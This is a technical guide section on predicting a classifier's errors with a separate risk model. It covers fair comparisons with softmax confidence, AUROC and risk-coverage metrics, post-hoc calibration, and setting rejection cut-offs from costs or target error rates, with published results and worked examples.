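| Squared error on error labels | The chance of error, learned less precisely for very safe inputs | When some error labels are wrong, or only the riskiest inputs matter |
| TCP regression | The probability that the base model is expected to give the correct class | When errors are scarce and the base model's probabilities are informative |
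| Focal loss | The chance of error, moved towards 0.5 | When easy right answers dominate training and a test on held-out data shows a gain |
| Steep slope | A distorted scale that rises with the chance of error | Only if it beats both softmax confidence and a well-trained binary cross-entropy model |
| Pairwise ranking | The log-odds of an error, up to an unknown constant | When only the order matters and most batches contain errors |
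| Joint training | A decision to accept or reject at one cost | When the base model is still in training and the cost of rejection is settled |

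## Testing the risk classifier against the model's own confidence

A fair test compares the risk classifier with softmax confidence on the same frozen base model and the same test samples. Neither the base model nor the risk classifier should have been trained or tuned on those samples.

If the base model changes between methods, the errors to be detected change too. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method which retrains the base model in effect creates its own test set. For example, retraining might add mistakes that are easy to detect, which would raise the AUROC while making the whole system worse.

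### The scores to compare

The test should include four scores:

1. softmax confidence
2. a simple model fitted on the base model's outputs, such as a logistic regression
3. the risk classifier alone
4. the risk classifier combined with softmax confidence

Rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. When a network is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of its highest probabilities to exactly 1, so confidence can no longer rank those samples. Jaeger and colleagues found that the AUROC of a vision transformer's softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 was 85.9% in 32-bit arithmetic and 94.9% in 64-bit. A new method could therefore appear to beat the 32-bit baseline by nine points only because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax.

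Comparing the risk classifier with a simple regression shows whether the classifier needs its extra inputs. The regression should use softmax confidence, the predicted class and the gap between the two highest logits, because using confidence alone would leave the samples' ranking unchanged. With the predicted class, the regression can learn, for example, that the base model is often wrong when it predicts "coat", which seems to be part of what Scholz and colleagues' monitoring model learned. If a large risk classifier only matches the regression, the regression is the better choice.

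Another logistic regression can combine the risk logit with the softmax confidence. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses this design to test a new signal. It fits one regression with the signal and one without it, then reports the change in AUROC and in the area under the risk-coverage curve (explained later in this section).

The developer should fit the combination on samples that the risk classifier did not train on, such as the calibration part of the data. Risk values are too accurate on the classifier's own training samples, so a regression fitted there would give them too much weight. For the same reason, *ShiftGuard* (2026) computes its distance-based score with 1,000 reference images that it does not use to fit the combination.

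A score that works well alone may add almost nothing to softmax confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested scores that measure how unusual an image's internal features are. Comparing the features with those of the predicted class, rather than all training images, raised the AUROC of the score alone by 5.6 percentage points. Combining the score with softmax confidence reduced this advantage to about 0.2 points, because softmax confidence already contained most of the same information.

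If the system has to reject inputs before running the base model, only the risk classifier's standalone performance matters. Otherwise, its performance combined with softmax confidence matters more, since the base model produces that confidence anyway.

### Measuring the uncertainty of the comparison

The precision of the comparison depends mostly on the number of errors in the test set. In the invented table, the AUROC of 0.867 has a standard error of about 0.007, and the 700 errors account for 94% of its variance. With 2,000 test inputs and 140 errors, the standard error would be 0.016, giving a 95% interval of about ±0.03, which is larger than many published gains. A report should state the number of errors as well as the number of samples.

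A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of the difference between two scores. It draws test samples at random with replacement, computes both AUROCs on the same draw and records the difference:

```
for b = 1 to 2000:
    draw n of the n test samples with replacement
    d[b] = AUROC(risk value) - AUROC(1 - softmax confidence)
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of d
```

Both scores should be computed on the same bootstrap draws because they often miss the same errors. A draw with many of these errors lowers both AUROCs, so the difference between them varies less than it would with separate draws. When the test set contains groups of similar samples, such as neighbouring video frames, the bootstrap should draw whole groups.

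The interval accounts only for randomness in the choice of test samples. Training is also random, so the developer should train the risk classifier several times and report how much the results vary.

### Why the risk classifier's accuracy misleads

In the invented example, never flagging anything gives 93% accuracy. A cut-off of 0.15 catches 77% of the errors, but its accuracy is only 83.8%. Choosing a risk classifier by accuracy would therefore favour one that rarely flags anything.

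The same problem appears in reverse when the base model is poor. If it gets 80% of its answers wrong, a classifier that always predicts an error is 80% accurate. Ranking measures avoid the problem because a classifier that always makes the same prediction scores no better than chance on them.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as test samples are accepted one at a time, from the lowest risk value to the highest. At full coverage, selective risk always equals the base model's error rate. With a perfect ranking, it stays at zero until coverage reaches the base model's accuracy, because all the samples the model gets right are accepted before any it gets wrong.

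Three summaries of the curve are common. If e is the base model's error rate and E(k) is the number of errors among the k safest of n samples, they are:

- AURC, the area under the curve, which is the average of E(k)/k over all k from 1 to n
- excess AURC, which is AURC minus the best area possible at that error rate, e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)
- AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, which is the average of E(k)/n.

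AURC divides the accepted errors by the number of accepted inputs, and AUGRC divides them by the number of all inputs. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed AUGRC and showed that

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · e(1 − e) + e²/2.

These are the values for the invented example, multiplied by 1,000 as is usual in papers:

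| Summary | Random ranking | Five-band scores | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 70.0 | 16.8 | 2.5 |
| Excess AURC | 67.5 | 14.3 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 35.0 | 11.1 | 2.5 |

The AUGRC of 11.1 means that if a user chose the coverage at random, the system would on average accept a wrong answer for 1.1% of all inputs.

#### What the summaries hide

AURC gives great weight to errors that the score ranks as very safe, because they are in the accepted set even when it is small. Among 10,000 samples, an error ranked 10th safest adds about ten times as much to AURC as an error ranked 5,000th. For AUGRC, the ratio is only two.

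Traub and colleagues found a case where this weighting reversed a comparison. On CIFAR-10, one method had a more accurate base model and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. The base model made 446 errors, and most of the harm to AURC came from a few that the method ranked as very safe. Those images were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the test labels. The weighting is more reasonable for a system that will accept only its safest answers, if someone has checked the labels.

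Excess AURC only partly removes the effect of the base model's accuracy, although that is its purpose. A random ranking has an excess AURC of 67 when the base model is wrong on 7% of inputs and 179 when it is wrong on 20%, even though the ranking is equally useless in both cases.

With a fixed base model, excess AURC differs from AURC by a constant, so both rank the competing scores in the same order. AUGRC and AUROC also give the same ranking as each other, because the only other quantity in the formula is the error rate e, which is fixed. Reporting all four metrics therefore gives at most two different rankings.

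All these summaries average over every coverage, including ones that nobody would use. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) proposes measuring the excess area only where coverage is above the base model's accuracy. In its comparison of two transformer networks, both about 84% accurate on ImageNet, the excess AURC was 25.3 for one and 41.0 for the other over all coverages, but 6.45 and 6.53 over the narrower range. Almost all the difference came from coverages at which a user would reject more than 16% of the inputs.

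They also suggest reporting accuracy at the highest coverage at which a perfect ranking would reach 100%. In the invented example, that coverage is 93%, and the accepted answers are 95.7% accurate. For a particular application, selective risk at the coverage the system will have is more useful to report, with a bootstrap interval. AUROC or AUGRC can then summarise the rest of the curve.

### A ceiling on accuracy, and MetaErr's results

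Rejecting inputs cannot create right answers. If the base model has accuracy a on n test samples, it gives a·n right answers. At coverage c, the system accepts c·n samples, so the accuracy on them cannot exceed

a·n / (c·n) = a / c,

or 100% if a / c is larger than 1. In the invented example, the ceiling at 97% coverage is 0.93/0.97 = 95.9%, and the five-band scores reach 94.6%. Checking a published table against this limit takes one division per entry and needs no access to the data.

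Totakura and Chakraborty recently tested almost exactly this method with MetaErr, a ResNet-50 risk classifier, on GoogLeNet image classifiers. They sorted the test images by the predicted probability of a right answer, measured the base model's accuracy at coverages from 10% to 100%, and averaged the results over three runs. They also combined MetaErr's probability with the softmax confidence by taking the mean of the two.

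The deliberately weak base models had an accuracy of 64.08% on CIFAR-10, 23.16% on CIFAR-100 and 19.55% on SVHN. A model that always answered "1", the most common digit, would score about the same on SVHN.

The table gives some of the reported accuracies next to their ceilings, in percent:

| Dataset | Coverage | Ceiling | Softmax confidence | MetaErr | MetaErr with softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
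| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 91.54 | 90.87 | 91.51 | 92.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 80.10 | 78.76 | 80.07 | 81.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 71.20 | 70.19 | 71.17 | 72.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 77.20 | 76.19 | 77.19 | 78.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 46.32 | 45.11 | 46.31 | 46.86 |
| SVHN | 30% | 65.17 | 63.19 | 65.19 | 66.53 |
| SVHN | 50% | 39.10 | 37.45 | 39.11 | 40.78 |

At these coverages, MetaErr alone appears to beat softmax confidence by 0.6 to 2 points. The combination appears to do better still, but every figure in the last column is above its ceiling. At 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, the system accepts 7,000 of the 10,000 test images. An accuracy of 92.54% on those images would require 6,478 right answers, but the base model gave only 6,408 on the whole test set.

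Averaging over runs cannot explain the excess, because the ceiling applies to each run and therefore to the average. Rounding could account for only about 0.01 points. The paper and its supplement do not explain the excess either. They describe the usual procedure of sorting the test samples and measuring accuracy on the top part, and every method has the same accuracy at full coverage.

Like the combination, some of the competing methods have reported accuracies above the ceiling, so the tables cannot be right as printed. On CIFAR-100 at 50% coverage, Energy, a score computed from the base model's logits, has a reported accuracy of 48.36%, two points above the ceiling. At 80% coverage, a method based on feature density has a reported accuracy of 30.67%, compared with a ceiling of 28.95%.

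MetaErr's reported figures are possible, allowing for rounding, but only if its ranking was almost perfect. On CIFAR-100, the base model classified about 2,316 images correctly, and the reported accuracy at 30% coverage means that MetaErr placed all of them among the 3,000 images it rated lowest-risk. That would be extraordinary for a network trained for five epochs with only the image as input. Results this good are usually a reason to check whether test labels leaked into training, although nothing in the paper shows that they did.

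The softmax figures are also surprisingly good. They imply that softmax confidence placed about 2,286 of the same 2,316 right answers in its top 3,000, but its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only about 86% in Corbière and colleagues' experiments.

Totakura and Chakraborty report a less direct test, pseudo-labelling, that does not run into the ceiling. A model labels new images itself and then trains on the labels that seem most reliable. They used MetaErr to choose those labels, starting from true labels for 10% of the training images. Final accuracy was 47.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on SVHN, compared with 45.6% and 21.1% for the best competing method. With true labels for only 1% of CIFAR-10, there was no gain. These results suggest that MetaErr learned something useful, but they do not show how well it predicts errors. Until someone corrects or reproduces the main tables, the gains over softmax confidence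 should not count as evidence for the method.

### The Risk Advisor

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, tested a second model on a wider range of base models. Their Risk Advisor is an ensemble of ten boosted-tree models, each trained on the base model's training data to predict whether the base model will be wrong. They used scikit-learn, whose boosted-tree classifier minimises binary cross-entropy by default.

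The Risk Advisor's score is more complicated than a risk value. If p is the average error probability over the ten models, the score is

p + H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the entropy of the prediction. Lahoti and colleagues divide it into uncertainty from noisy data, which they estimate from each model's own entropy, and uncertainty from a lack of similar training data, which shows up as disagreement between the models. They then add the two parts with equal weight, which gives H(p) again, so the score depends only on p.

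This formula can rank very risky inputs below less risky ones. The score rises until p reaches 2/3 and then falls, so an input with a 95% chance of error scores 1.24 while one with a 40% chance scores 1.37. Below 2/3, the formula ranks inputs in the same order as p does. When errors are rare, few inputs have a p above 2/3, so the experiments in effect test an ordinary risk classifier.

Lahoti and colleagues tested the Risk Advisor on three image datasets and six tabular datasets, such as census and law-school records. In four of the tabular datasets, the test data included groups or regions missing from the training data. They compared the Risk Advisor with two other scores, each averaged over five runs. One was the base model's own confidence, in a form suited to the type of model. The other was Trust Score, which divides a sample's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from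 the predicted class.

The table shows AUROCs for some of the 27 combinations of dataset and base model:

| Dataset | Base model | Own confidence | Trust Score | Risk Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional network | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Census income | small neural network | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
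| Census income | random forest | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Law school | logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Law school | small neural network | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Heart disease | random forest | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The Risk Advisor beat the base model's own confidence in 23 combinations, tied in three and lost in one. It beat Trust Score in 26.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the base model. For neural networks, it was 0.02 or less on the three image datasets and on the ordinary census and law-school data. The large gains on those two tabular datasets came with logistic regression and random forests. A logistic regression can miss patterns that boosted trees find easily, so the second model may have succeeded partly because it was better suited to the data. If so, replacing the base model with boosted trees and using their own confidence might work better. Lahoti and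 colleagues did not test this.

The softmax confidence baseline was also weaker than usual on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.91 to 0.93 in the experiments described earlier. The gain of 0.02 might disappear with a better base model. The tables omit the spread across runs and the number of test errors, so it is hard to tell how many of the small gains are real.

Lahoti and colleagues also sent the riskiest inputs to an oracle that always answers correctly, and measured the benefit with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. With an oracle, this ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so these results add no new evidence beyond the AUROCs. For logistic regression on the law-school data, an AUROC of 0.83 gives 0.66, and they report 0.65.

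### Learned scores in larger benchmarks

Papers that propose a new score usually test it on a few datasets of their own choosing. Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare such scores under the same conditions, with several runs for each dataset. It included three learned scores:

- ConfidNet, which regresses the true class probability
- DeepGamblers, which gives the classifier an extra output for declining to answer
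- a method by DeVries and Taylor, which trains a confidence output together with the classifier.

The table gives AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) for convolutional networks on ordinary test data. The second column of figures is for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with different units switched off each time and averages the softmax outputs.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
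|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| ImageNet in 13 broad classes | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
| Tumour slides | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 |

No learned score was reliably better than softmax confidence. ConfidNet did better on three datasets and worse on three, including much worse on the wildlife photographs. Its best result was on the tumour slides, where results varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs instead of five. Softmax with dropout beat plain softmax confidence on all six datasets, although it takes 50 times as many runs of the base model.

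These figures combine the base model's accuracy with the quality of the ranking. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than softmax with dropout, which agrees with its original paper. But dropout made the base model more accurate and gave a lower overall AURC. The AURC is the relevant result for someone who can still change the base model, while the AUROC comparison with plain softmax confidence is more informative for someone who cannot.

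In Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, Monte Carlo dropout scores were among the best. This casts further doubt on MetaErr's tables, in which dropout ranked images no better than chance.

Traub and colleagues later ran the same benchmark with AUGRC in place of AURC, using 13 scores and 500 bootstrap samples of each test set. The three best scores changed on five of the six datasets. The choice of metric can therefore affect which method appears best, especially when the leading methods perform similarly.

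Later comparisons also find that softmax confidence is hard to beat. Liu and colleagues compared it with four other scores computed from the same outputs, on four datasets of human actions. The best alternative improved the AUROC by at most 0.4 points, and on one dataset none improved it. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about more elaborate scores, and cites a benchmark on medical images in which no score was best in every case.

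Shin and Kim compared softmax confidence with 18 other scores and with their own method, which combines softmax confidence with a measure of unusual features. Their tests mostly used altered or unusual images, which a later section covers. Their method raised the average AUROC only from 0.854 to 0.855 for a vision transformer whose softmax confidence was already good, but from 0.832 to 0.841 for a network whose softmax confidence was weaker. The gain also depended on the quality of the softmax confidence between two versions of the same network that differed only in their final training.

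None of these benchmarks includes a risk classifier trained on held-out errors with binary cross-entropy. They show that learned scores do not always beat the model's own confidence, but they do not show how well this method would do with plenty of errors to learn from. Shin and Kim's results suggest first measuring the AUROC of softmax confidence on held-out data, which is quick and requires no training. If the AUROC is already close to 1, a risk classifier has little room to improve on it.

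## Calibrating risk values and deciding which inputs to reject or flag

Even when a risk classifier beats softmax confidence in a fair test, the developer still has to decide which inputs to reject. If the developer weighs the harm of errors against the effort of reviews, the risk values have to be close to the true probabilities of error. Ranking the inputs by risk is enough if the decision depends only on how many the reviewers can handle.

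### Why trained risk values can be wrong

Expected binary cross-entropy is lowest when a classifier outputs the true probability of error, but the classifier can reach that minimum only if some setting of its parameters gives the right probability for every input. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show how far off the best available setting can be. In their example, restated with error labels, the risk classifier sees a single number x, and half of the base model's answers are wrong. Values of x are spread evenly from −3 to 1 for right answers and from −1 to 3 for wrong ones. The true probability of error is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

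Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these three flat steps. The curve with the lowest loss gives a risk value of about 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true chance is 0.5. A constant risk value of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated here but would have a higher loss.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output would lower its expected loss. For real networks, they consider only functions that change gradually, and show that if none of these lowers the loss much, the classifier is close to calibrated. They think this explains why many recent networks are well calibrated. A few extra layers could apply such a function, so thorough training should already have made the improvement.

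This explanation requires a low loss on new data as well as on the training data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their low training loss did not imply a low loss on new images, and their confidences were poorly calibrated. A risk classifier trained on a few hundred errors is more like these older networks than like one trained on a very large dataset.

When to stop training also matters. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) divides a classifier's expected loss into calibration error, which correcting the output values could remove, and refinement error, which would remain. If the risk classifier in the invented example output half of each correct risk value, its loss of 0.196 nats would consist of 0.179 nats of refinement error and 0.017 nats of calibration error. When Berta and colleagues trained an image network on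 CIFAR-10, the two errors were lowest at different times. Stopping at the lowest validation loss, as in the pseudocode given earlier, is therefore a compromise between minimizing the two.

They suggest rescaling the scores after each pass through the data, measuring the validation loss of the rescaled scores, and then calibrating the version of the model with the lowest loss. In their experiments, this gave a lower test loss across several kinds of model and data.

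### Repairing the risk values on separate data

Post-hoc calibration fits a simple correction to the risk classifier's output without changing the classifier itself. The developer should fit this correction on the calibration part of the data.

Platt scaling corrects the logit z with two numbers:

z′ = a·z + b.

The developer chooses a and b to minimise binary cross-entropy on the calibration samples. This is a logistic regression with the logit as its only input. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme risk values towards 0.5, and b moves all the logits up or down. The table shows the result for the invented example if every risk value from the classifier were half the correct value. The fitted values are a = 1.11 and b = 1.14.

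| Risk value before | Risk value after Platt scaling | Observed error rate | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 1% | 6,000 |
| 0.025 | 0.051 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 0.075 | 0.161 | 15% | 1,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.313 | 30% | 700 |
| 0.30 | 0.549 | 60% | 300 |

The correction lowers the loss from 0.196 to 0.179, which removes almost all of the calibration error. It is not exact, because the logit of a halved probability is not a linear function of the original logit. If a is positive, Platt scaling also keeps the inputs in the same order, so the AUROC does not change.

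Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number T:

z′ = z / T.

Temperature scaling cannot shift the logits, so a risk value above 0.5 stays above 0.5 for any T. This makes it unsuitable for scores from a class-weighted loss. In the invented example, the weight of 13.3 raises a risk value of 0.15 to 0.70. Platt scaling can undo the weight exactly, with a = 1 and b = −2.59.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling did not correct the scores of tree-based models trained with class weights to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. The scores were clustered near both ends of the scale. Platt scaling halved the calibration error of the two worst-calibrated models but made an already well-calibrated one slightly worse.

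Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases. Suppose six calibration samples, sorted from the lowest risk value to the highest, have the error labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving the new risk values 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With more data, the method keeps merging and averaging neighbours until no value is lower than the one before it.

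Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the inputs, but it overfits more easily than Platt scaling, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes in its summary of calibration methods. In the example with six samples, isotonic regression gives some inputs a risk value of exactly 0. If the base model gets one of them wrong, the binary cross-entropy is infinite. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, so inputs on the same step get the same risk value and some of the original ranking is lost.

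#### Which correction works best

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller et al., 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. On binary tasks, the best methods on average were Platt scaling of the logits and two similar methods that each have one more parameter, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. Smooth corrections generally did better than step functions such as isotonic regression.

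How much correction helped depended on the original model. In 832 experiments with older types of models for tabular data, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected probabilities. In 13 experiments with image networks, nearly every comparison favoured correction, although these experiments used only three datasets. One version of Platt scaling, based on scikit-learn's, applies the formula to the probability instead of the logit. It made predictions worse than no correction in the 832 tabular experiments.

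*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) reports a less favourable result for Platt scaling. Across 21 classifiers for tabular data, it lowered the log loss (binary cross-entropy) by 9.75% on average but helped in only 49.8% of cases. Beta calibration lowered the log loss by 13.7% and helped in 67.1% of cases. Isotonic regression slightly raised the log loss but lowered the squared error by 3.74%, probably because log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, such as a risk value of exactly 0 for a sample the model gets wrong.

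In the same study, calibration often made the strongest classifiers worse. This may be partly because the calibrated models had fewer training samples than the uncalibrated ones, since some were held out for calibration. A developer who has already set aside calibration data does not lose any more training samples by calibrating.

Neither benchmark included classifiers that predict another model's errors. Platt scaling of the logits is still a reasonable default for a risk classifier, because it fits only two parameters and so needs few errors. With 2,000 calibration samples and 140 errors, the shift b has a standard error of about 0.1 when a is fixed, so the odds are uncertain by about 10%. Isotonic regression is worth trying when there are thousands of errors and the reliability check shows a pattern that Platt scaling cannot correct.

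#### Checking reliability by band

To check the corrected risk values, the developer sorts the test samples into bands by risk value. In each band, the average risk value should be close to the observed error rate. Whether a difference between them is meaningful depends on the number of samples. In the table above, the top band has a corrected risk value of 0.55 and an observed error rate of 60%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. With a fifth as many test samples, the standard error would be 6.3 points, and a difference of this size would be too small to detect.

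Bands of equal width work badly when most inputs are safe. In the invented example, a band from 0 to 0.1 would hold 8,000 of the 10,000 inputs, and its average would hide any mistakes the classifier makes in distinguishing a 1% risk from a 5% risk. Bands with equal numbers of inputs, or narrower bands around the cut-off, are more informative.

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between risk values and observed rates, weighted by the number of inputs in each band. For the halved scores, it is 0.035. But it would be zero for a classifier that gave every input a risk value of 0.07. Manokhin and Grønhaug included a constant prediction like this among their 21 classifiers, and it had the best average rank on a measure related to expected calibration error.

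In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues recommend comparing the loss on test data before and after calibration. Calibration cannot add information about the inputs, so any real fall in loss comes from better calibration. The loss also reflects any harmful ties the correction creates. The developer should keep the correction only if it lowers the test loss, and check the bands of risk values for remaining problems.

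### Setting the cut-off from costs

Suppose that a wrong answer costs E, a review costs R, and reviewers are always right. Accepting an input with a probability of error p costs pE on average, while rejecting it costs R. Rejection is therefore cheaper when pE > R, or

p > R / E.

This is Chow's rule in terms of costs. If an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, the cut-off is 0.1. In the invented example, this means rejecting the top three bands:

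| Reject from | Reviews | Errors left | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 700 | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 520 | 300 | 5,200 | 5,500 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 310 | 1,000 | 3,100 | 4,100 |
| 0.15 | 2,000 | 160 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 60 | 4,000 | 600 | 4,600 |

A cut-off of 0.5 would cost 5,500. The lowest-cost policy sends 1,460 correct answers to reviewers to catch 540 errors, which is worthwhile because each error costs as much as ten reviews.

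The rule works only with calibrated risk values. If the risk classifier output half the correct value for every input, a cut-off of 0.1 would reject only the top two bands, and the total cost would rise to 4,100. The lowest uncorrected score from the class-weighted loss is 0.12, which is above the cut-off, so using those scores would send every input to review. That would cost 10,000, compared with 7,000 for having no risk classifier.

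Only mistakes that move a risk value across the cut-off change the decision, so the reliability check matters most around the cut-off.

A developer with labelled calibration data can also calculate the total cost at each cut-off and choose the one with the lowest, as in the table. This method only needs the scores to rank the inputs correctly, so it would also work with the halved or weighted scores. Calibrated risk values become necessary when costs vary between inputs. For example, a mistake about a large payment may cost a hundred times as much as one about a small payment, so the two need different cut-offs. There may be too few labelled samples to find each cut-off this way.

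#### When some errors cost more than others

A risk value does not show which mistake the base model is likely to make. In general, the system should compare R with the expected cost of the base model's answer. To compute this expected cost, multiply the probability of each possible correct class by the cost of giving this answer when that class is correct, then add the results. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) calls this quantity the conditional risk and uses it in its version of the rule. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues) extends the rule to losses that score a predicted probability instead of a single answer. An ideal system then rejects an input when the expected loss reaches the rejection cost.

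With two classes, the risk value and the base model's prediction are enough to decide whether to flag an input for review, because the prediction determines which kind of mistake is possible. If missing a tumour is as bad as doing 100 reviews and a false alarm is as bad as doing 5, the cut-off is 0.01 when the base model predicts no tumour and 0.2 when it predicts one.

### Setting the cut-off without costs

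These costs can be hard to state. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores*, discuss this problem for prostate cancer, where both missed cases and false alarms can do serious harm. They describe two alternatives from earlier work. The developer can fix the coverage and minimize the selective risk, or cap the selective risk and maximize the coverage.

#### Why the safest inputs should be accepted first

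At any coverage, the system should accept the inputs with the lowest true probabilities of error. If it must accept exactly k inputs, the expected number of errors is the sum of their error probabilities. Replacing an accepted input that has a 30% chance of error with a rejected one that has a 5% chance removes 0.25 expected errors and leaves the coverage unchanged. Such swaps can continue until the accepted inputs are the k safest, so no other choice of k inputs has a lower selective risk.

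Franc and Prusa prove that a cut-off on the conditional risk is also optimal for a target error rate. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order works equally well, so a developer with either kind of target does not need calibrated values.

The cut-off for a target error rate is higher than the target because the target is an average over all accepted inputs, while the cut-off applies to the riskiest of them. Suppose the target in the invented example is 3%. Accepting the two safest bands gives an error rate of 2.0%, so a random two-thirds of the inputs with a risk value of 0.15 can also be accepted, which brings coverage to 86.7%. By Chow's rule, accepting only some of the inputs at 0.15 makes sense when a review costs 15% as much as an error. A developer who finds that ratio unreasonable should change the target.

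#### Target coverage

To reach 90% coverage, the developer sets the cut-off at the 90th percentile of the risk values on recent inputs, which requires no labels. If 1,000 inputs arrive each day, a cut-off that rejects 10% on average will usually reject between about 80 and 120. A team that can review exactly 100 inputs a day should instead collect the day's inputs and review the 100 with the highest risk values.

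If answers cannot wait until the end of the day, the system needs a fixed cut-off and some spare review capacity. It could also adjust the cut-off as the queue grows or shrinks.

#### Target error rate

Setting a target error rate requires labels, and the observed error rate is only an estimate. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.1 leaves 160 errors among 8,000 accepted inputs, or 2.0%. The true selective risk could be somewhat higher. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the error rate b at which a sample of this size would have 160 or fewer errors only 5% of the time. In general, for k errors among n accepted inputs and a failure probability δ, the bound is the solution of

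Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from n. In the example, b is about 2.3%, so the data supports a promise of 2.3% but not of 2.0%.

The 95% applies to a cut-off that the developer chose without looking at these labels. If the developer tries many cut-offs and picks the one with the most attractive bound, that bound may look good partly by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, correct for this in an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk:

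1. Sort the m labelled samples by score and start with a cut-off in the middle.
2. Calculate the upper bound for the accepted samples, using a failure probability of δ divided by the number of cut-offs to try.
3. If the bound is below the target, accept more inputs. Otherwise, accept fewer.
4. Halve the remaining range each time, which takes log₂ m steps, rounded up.

With 10,000 samples, there are 14 steps, each with its own bound. The chance that any bound fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, so an overall failure probability of 5% allows about 0.36% for each. The bound for 160 errors among 8,000 inputs then rises from 2.3% to about 2.5%.

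The developer can avoid the correction by using half of the samples to choose the cut-off and the other half to calculate a single bound. With 80 errors among 4,000 accepted inputs, this bound is about 2.4%, so in this case the two methods give similar results.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their algorithm on CIFAR-10 with softmax confidence as the score. The base model was wrong on about 6.5% of images. They chose the cut-offs on about 5,000 labelled images, tested them on about 5,000 others, and set the failure probability to 0.1%.

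| Target error rate | Guaranteed bound | Error rate on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.98% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

All the test error rates stayed below the bounds. The algorithm works with any score, including a risk value. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra. The bound still holds when the score is poor, but coverage may be very low or the final bound may be above the target, so the developer has to check the bound that the algorithm returns.

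The guarantee assumes that the labelled samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, so it can fail when the inputs change. The samples must also be new to both the base model and the risk classifier. The guarantee covers the average error rate over all accepted inputs, not the error rate for a particular class, group of people or single input.

### What to do with a rejected input

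A system can respond to a high risk value in several ways. It can abstain, which means giving no answer. It can send the input to a person or to a fallback model, or deliver the answer with a warning. The best cut-off depends on the response:

| Response | Average cost per input | Better than accepting when |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A | p > A/E |
| Send to a person | R + hE | p > R/E + h |
| Use a fallback model | F + fE | p > F/E + f |
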